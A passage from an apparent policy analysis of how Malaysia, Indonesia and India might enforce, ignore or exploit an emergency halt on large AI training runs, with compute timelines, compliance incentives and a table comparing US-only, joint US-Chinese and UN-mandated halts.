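| One week | $50 million | $5 million | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
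| 90 days | $637 million | $64 million | 3.1 × 10²⁶, about 60 per cent of Grok 4 |

A government would have no reason to defy the United States for less than a million dollars a day. Delay in the first week would more likely come from ministers who were waiting for evidence, asking lawyers about their powers or hoping Beijing would decide for them. Even so, a tenant could exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty several times over on the first day of such a delay.

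Within that day, Malaysia could send an order to every operator, Indonesia could telephone Indosat, and India could invoke its disaster law. Washington could stop American-owned sites and freeze chip deliveries. An unwilling Chinese tenant would be stopped only if the data centre's operator obeyed the host government's order.

Within a week, officials could visit the largest data halls and cut the power to any that refused to comply, since at least one big site in Johor keeps about two days of diesel. Washington could also put a defiant owner on the Entity List in that time, if officials had the evidence ready. But the tenant could use the same week to copy its half-trained model to another country.

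In 90 days, a willing government could build a register of chips, arrange regular inspections and perhaps pass an emergency law. A reluctant one could complete a round of talks with Washington without evicting anyone. Washington could refuse several chip licences in that time, but it could not complete a new tariff investigation if it took as long as the last one.

### Reasons to expect compliance, and reasons to doubt it

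Anthropic's June report, which Hahn quotes, called the incentive to break a halt quietly "enormous" because whoever continued could take the lead. In Johor, the data centre's tenant would take that lead. The Malaysian government would get some tax, wages and electricity payments but no model, and it would risk tariffs and the loss of chip supplies. India is a partial exception because it has its own developers, but they are too far behind to take the lead soon.

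An emergency halt would also probably follow a frightening event. If American officials could show that a model like the one training in Johor had just caused serious harm, a Malaysian prime minister would have to weigh the rent from the data centre against the safety of Malaysians. If he left the model running, he would have to explain why to voters. This is the best reason to expect compliance because it requires no threats, but Malaysia's own experts would need to be able to check the evidence quickly.

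A government that heard about the danger only from Washington, weeks or months after Washington had restricted Chinese access to the same chips for other reasons, could suspect that the halt was the next step in the same policy. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that a moratorium would need every government and every computer company to obey it. It names India among the powers unlikely to trust one another enough to stop, or to let other states inspect their hardware.

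That standard is too high for a halt that covers only the largest training runs, because few companies have enough chips for them. But trust is a problem for hosts as well as developers. If Malaysia evicted a Chinese tenant and Thailand took it in, Malaysia would lose the business and the world would be no safer. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, has urged South-East Asian countries to coordinate their response to the November chip rule and negotiate with Washington together. Doing the same in a halt would make them less afraid of losing tenants to a neighbour, though it could also make a joint refusal easier.

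Hahn writes that Singapore and its neighbours are not frontier developers and that the pause debate is "not ours to drive". He wants the region to focus on how it adopts AI. If ministers share this view, they will have given little thought to a halt before someone asks them to enforce one, and they may feel little obligation to a plan they did not help write. The most likely failure in an American-led halt is therefore that their governments respond slowly and incompletely. Openly inviting displaced developers would offend Washington for a modest benefit, most of which a government could get by doing nothing.

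### How the choice depends on who orders the halt

| Country and choice (author's judgement) | US-only halt | Joint US-Chinese halt | UN-mandated halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia enforces | Possible for a few named sites, after talks | Likely | Likely, with gaps in its records |
| Malaysia ignores | Likely for large Chinese tenants at first | Unlikely | Unlikely as a policy |
| Malaysia exploits | Unlikely in public | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
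| Indonesia enforces | Possible where one company controls the site | Likely, but slowly | Likely, but slowly |
| Indonesia ignores | Likely while ministries seek a joint position | Possible for small sites | Possible for small sites |
| Indonesia exploits | Unlikely, since it needs American chips | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| India enforces | Unlikely against Indian companies | Likely only if the limit spares Indian projects | Likely if the limit spares them, doubtful otherwise |
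| India ignores | Likely for Indian companies | Likely if the limit is very low | Possible if the limit is very low |
| India exploits | Possible through tax breaks it already offers | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

Malaysia's position changes most between a US-only halt and a joint one, because in a joint halt it would no longer have to choose between Washington and Beijing. A US-only halt could become more like a joint one if Beijing privately told ByteDance to comply, even if it criticised the halt in public.

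A UN mandate would add less for Malaysia than for Indonesia and India. It could pass the Security Council only if China didn't veto it, so the main political obstacle for Malaysia would already be gone. For Indonesia, the mandate would be consistent with the BRICS statements it has endorsed. India would have a law ready to carry out the mandate, but it has no permanent seat on the Council that would impose it, so it would probably bargain over the limit before the vote.

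India's gains and losses depend more on the halt's limit on model size than on money. A tariff could cost India more than it would cost Malaysia, but an earlier 25 per cent penalty did not make the Indian government order its refiners to stop buying Russian oil. If a halt let Indian developers build models as large as they had planned, the government would have little reason to risk defying it. If it stopped them well below the size of existing American and Chinese models, compensation for lost rent would not address India's objection.
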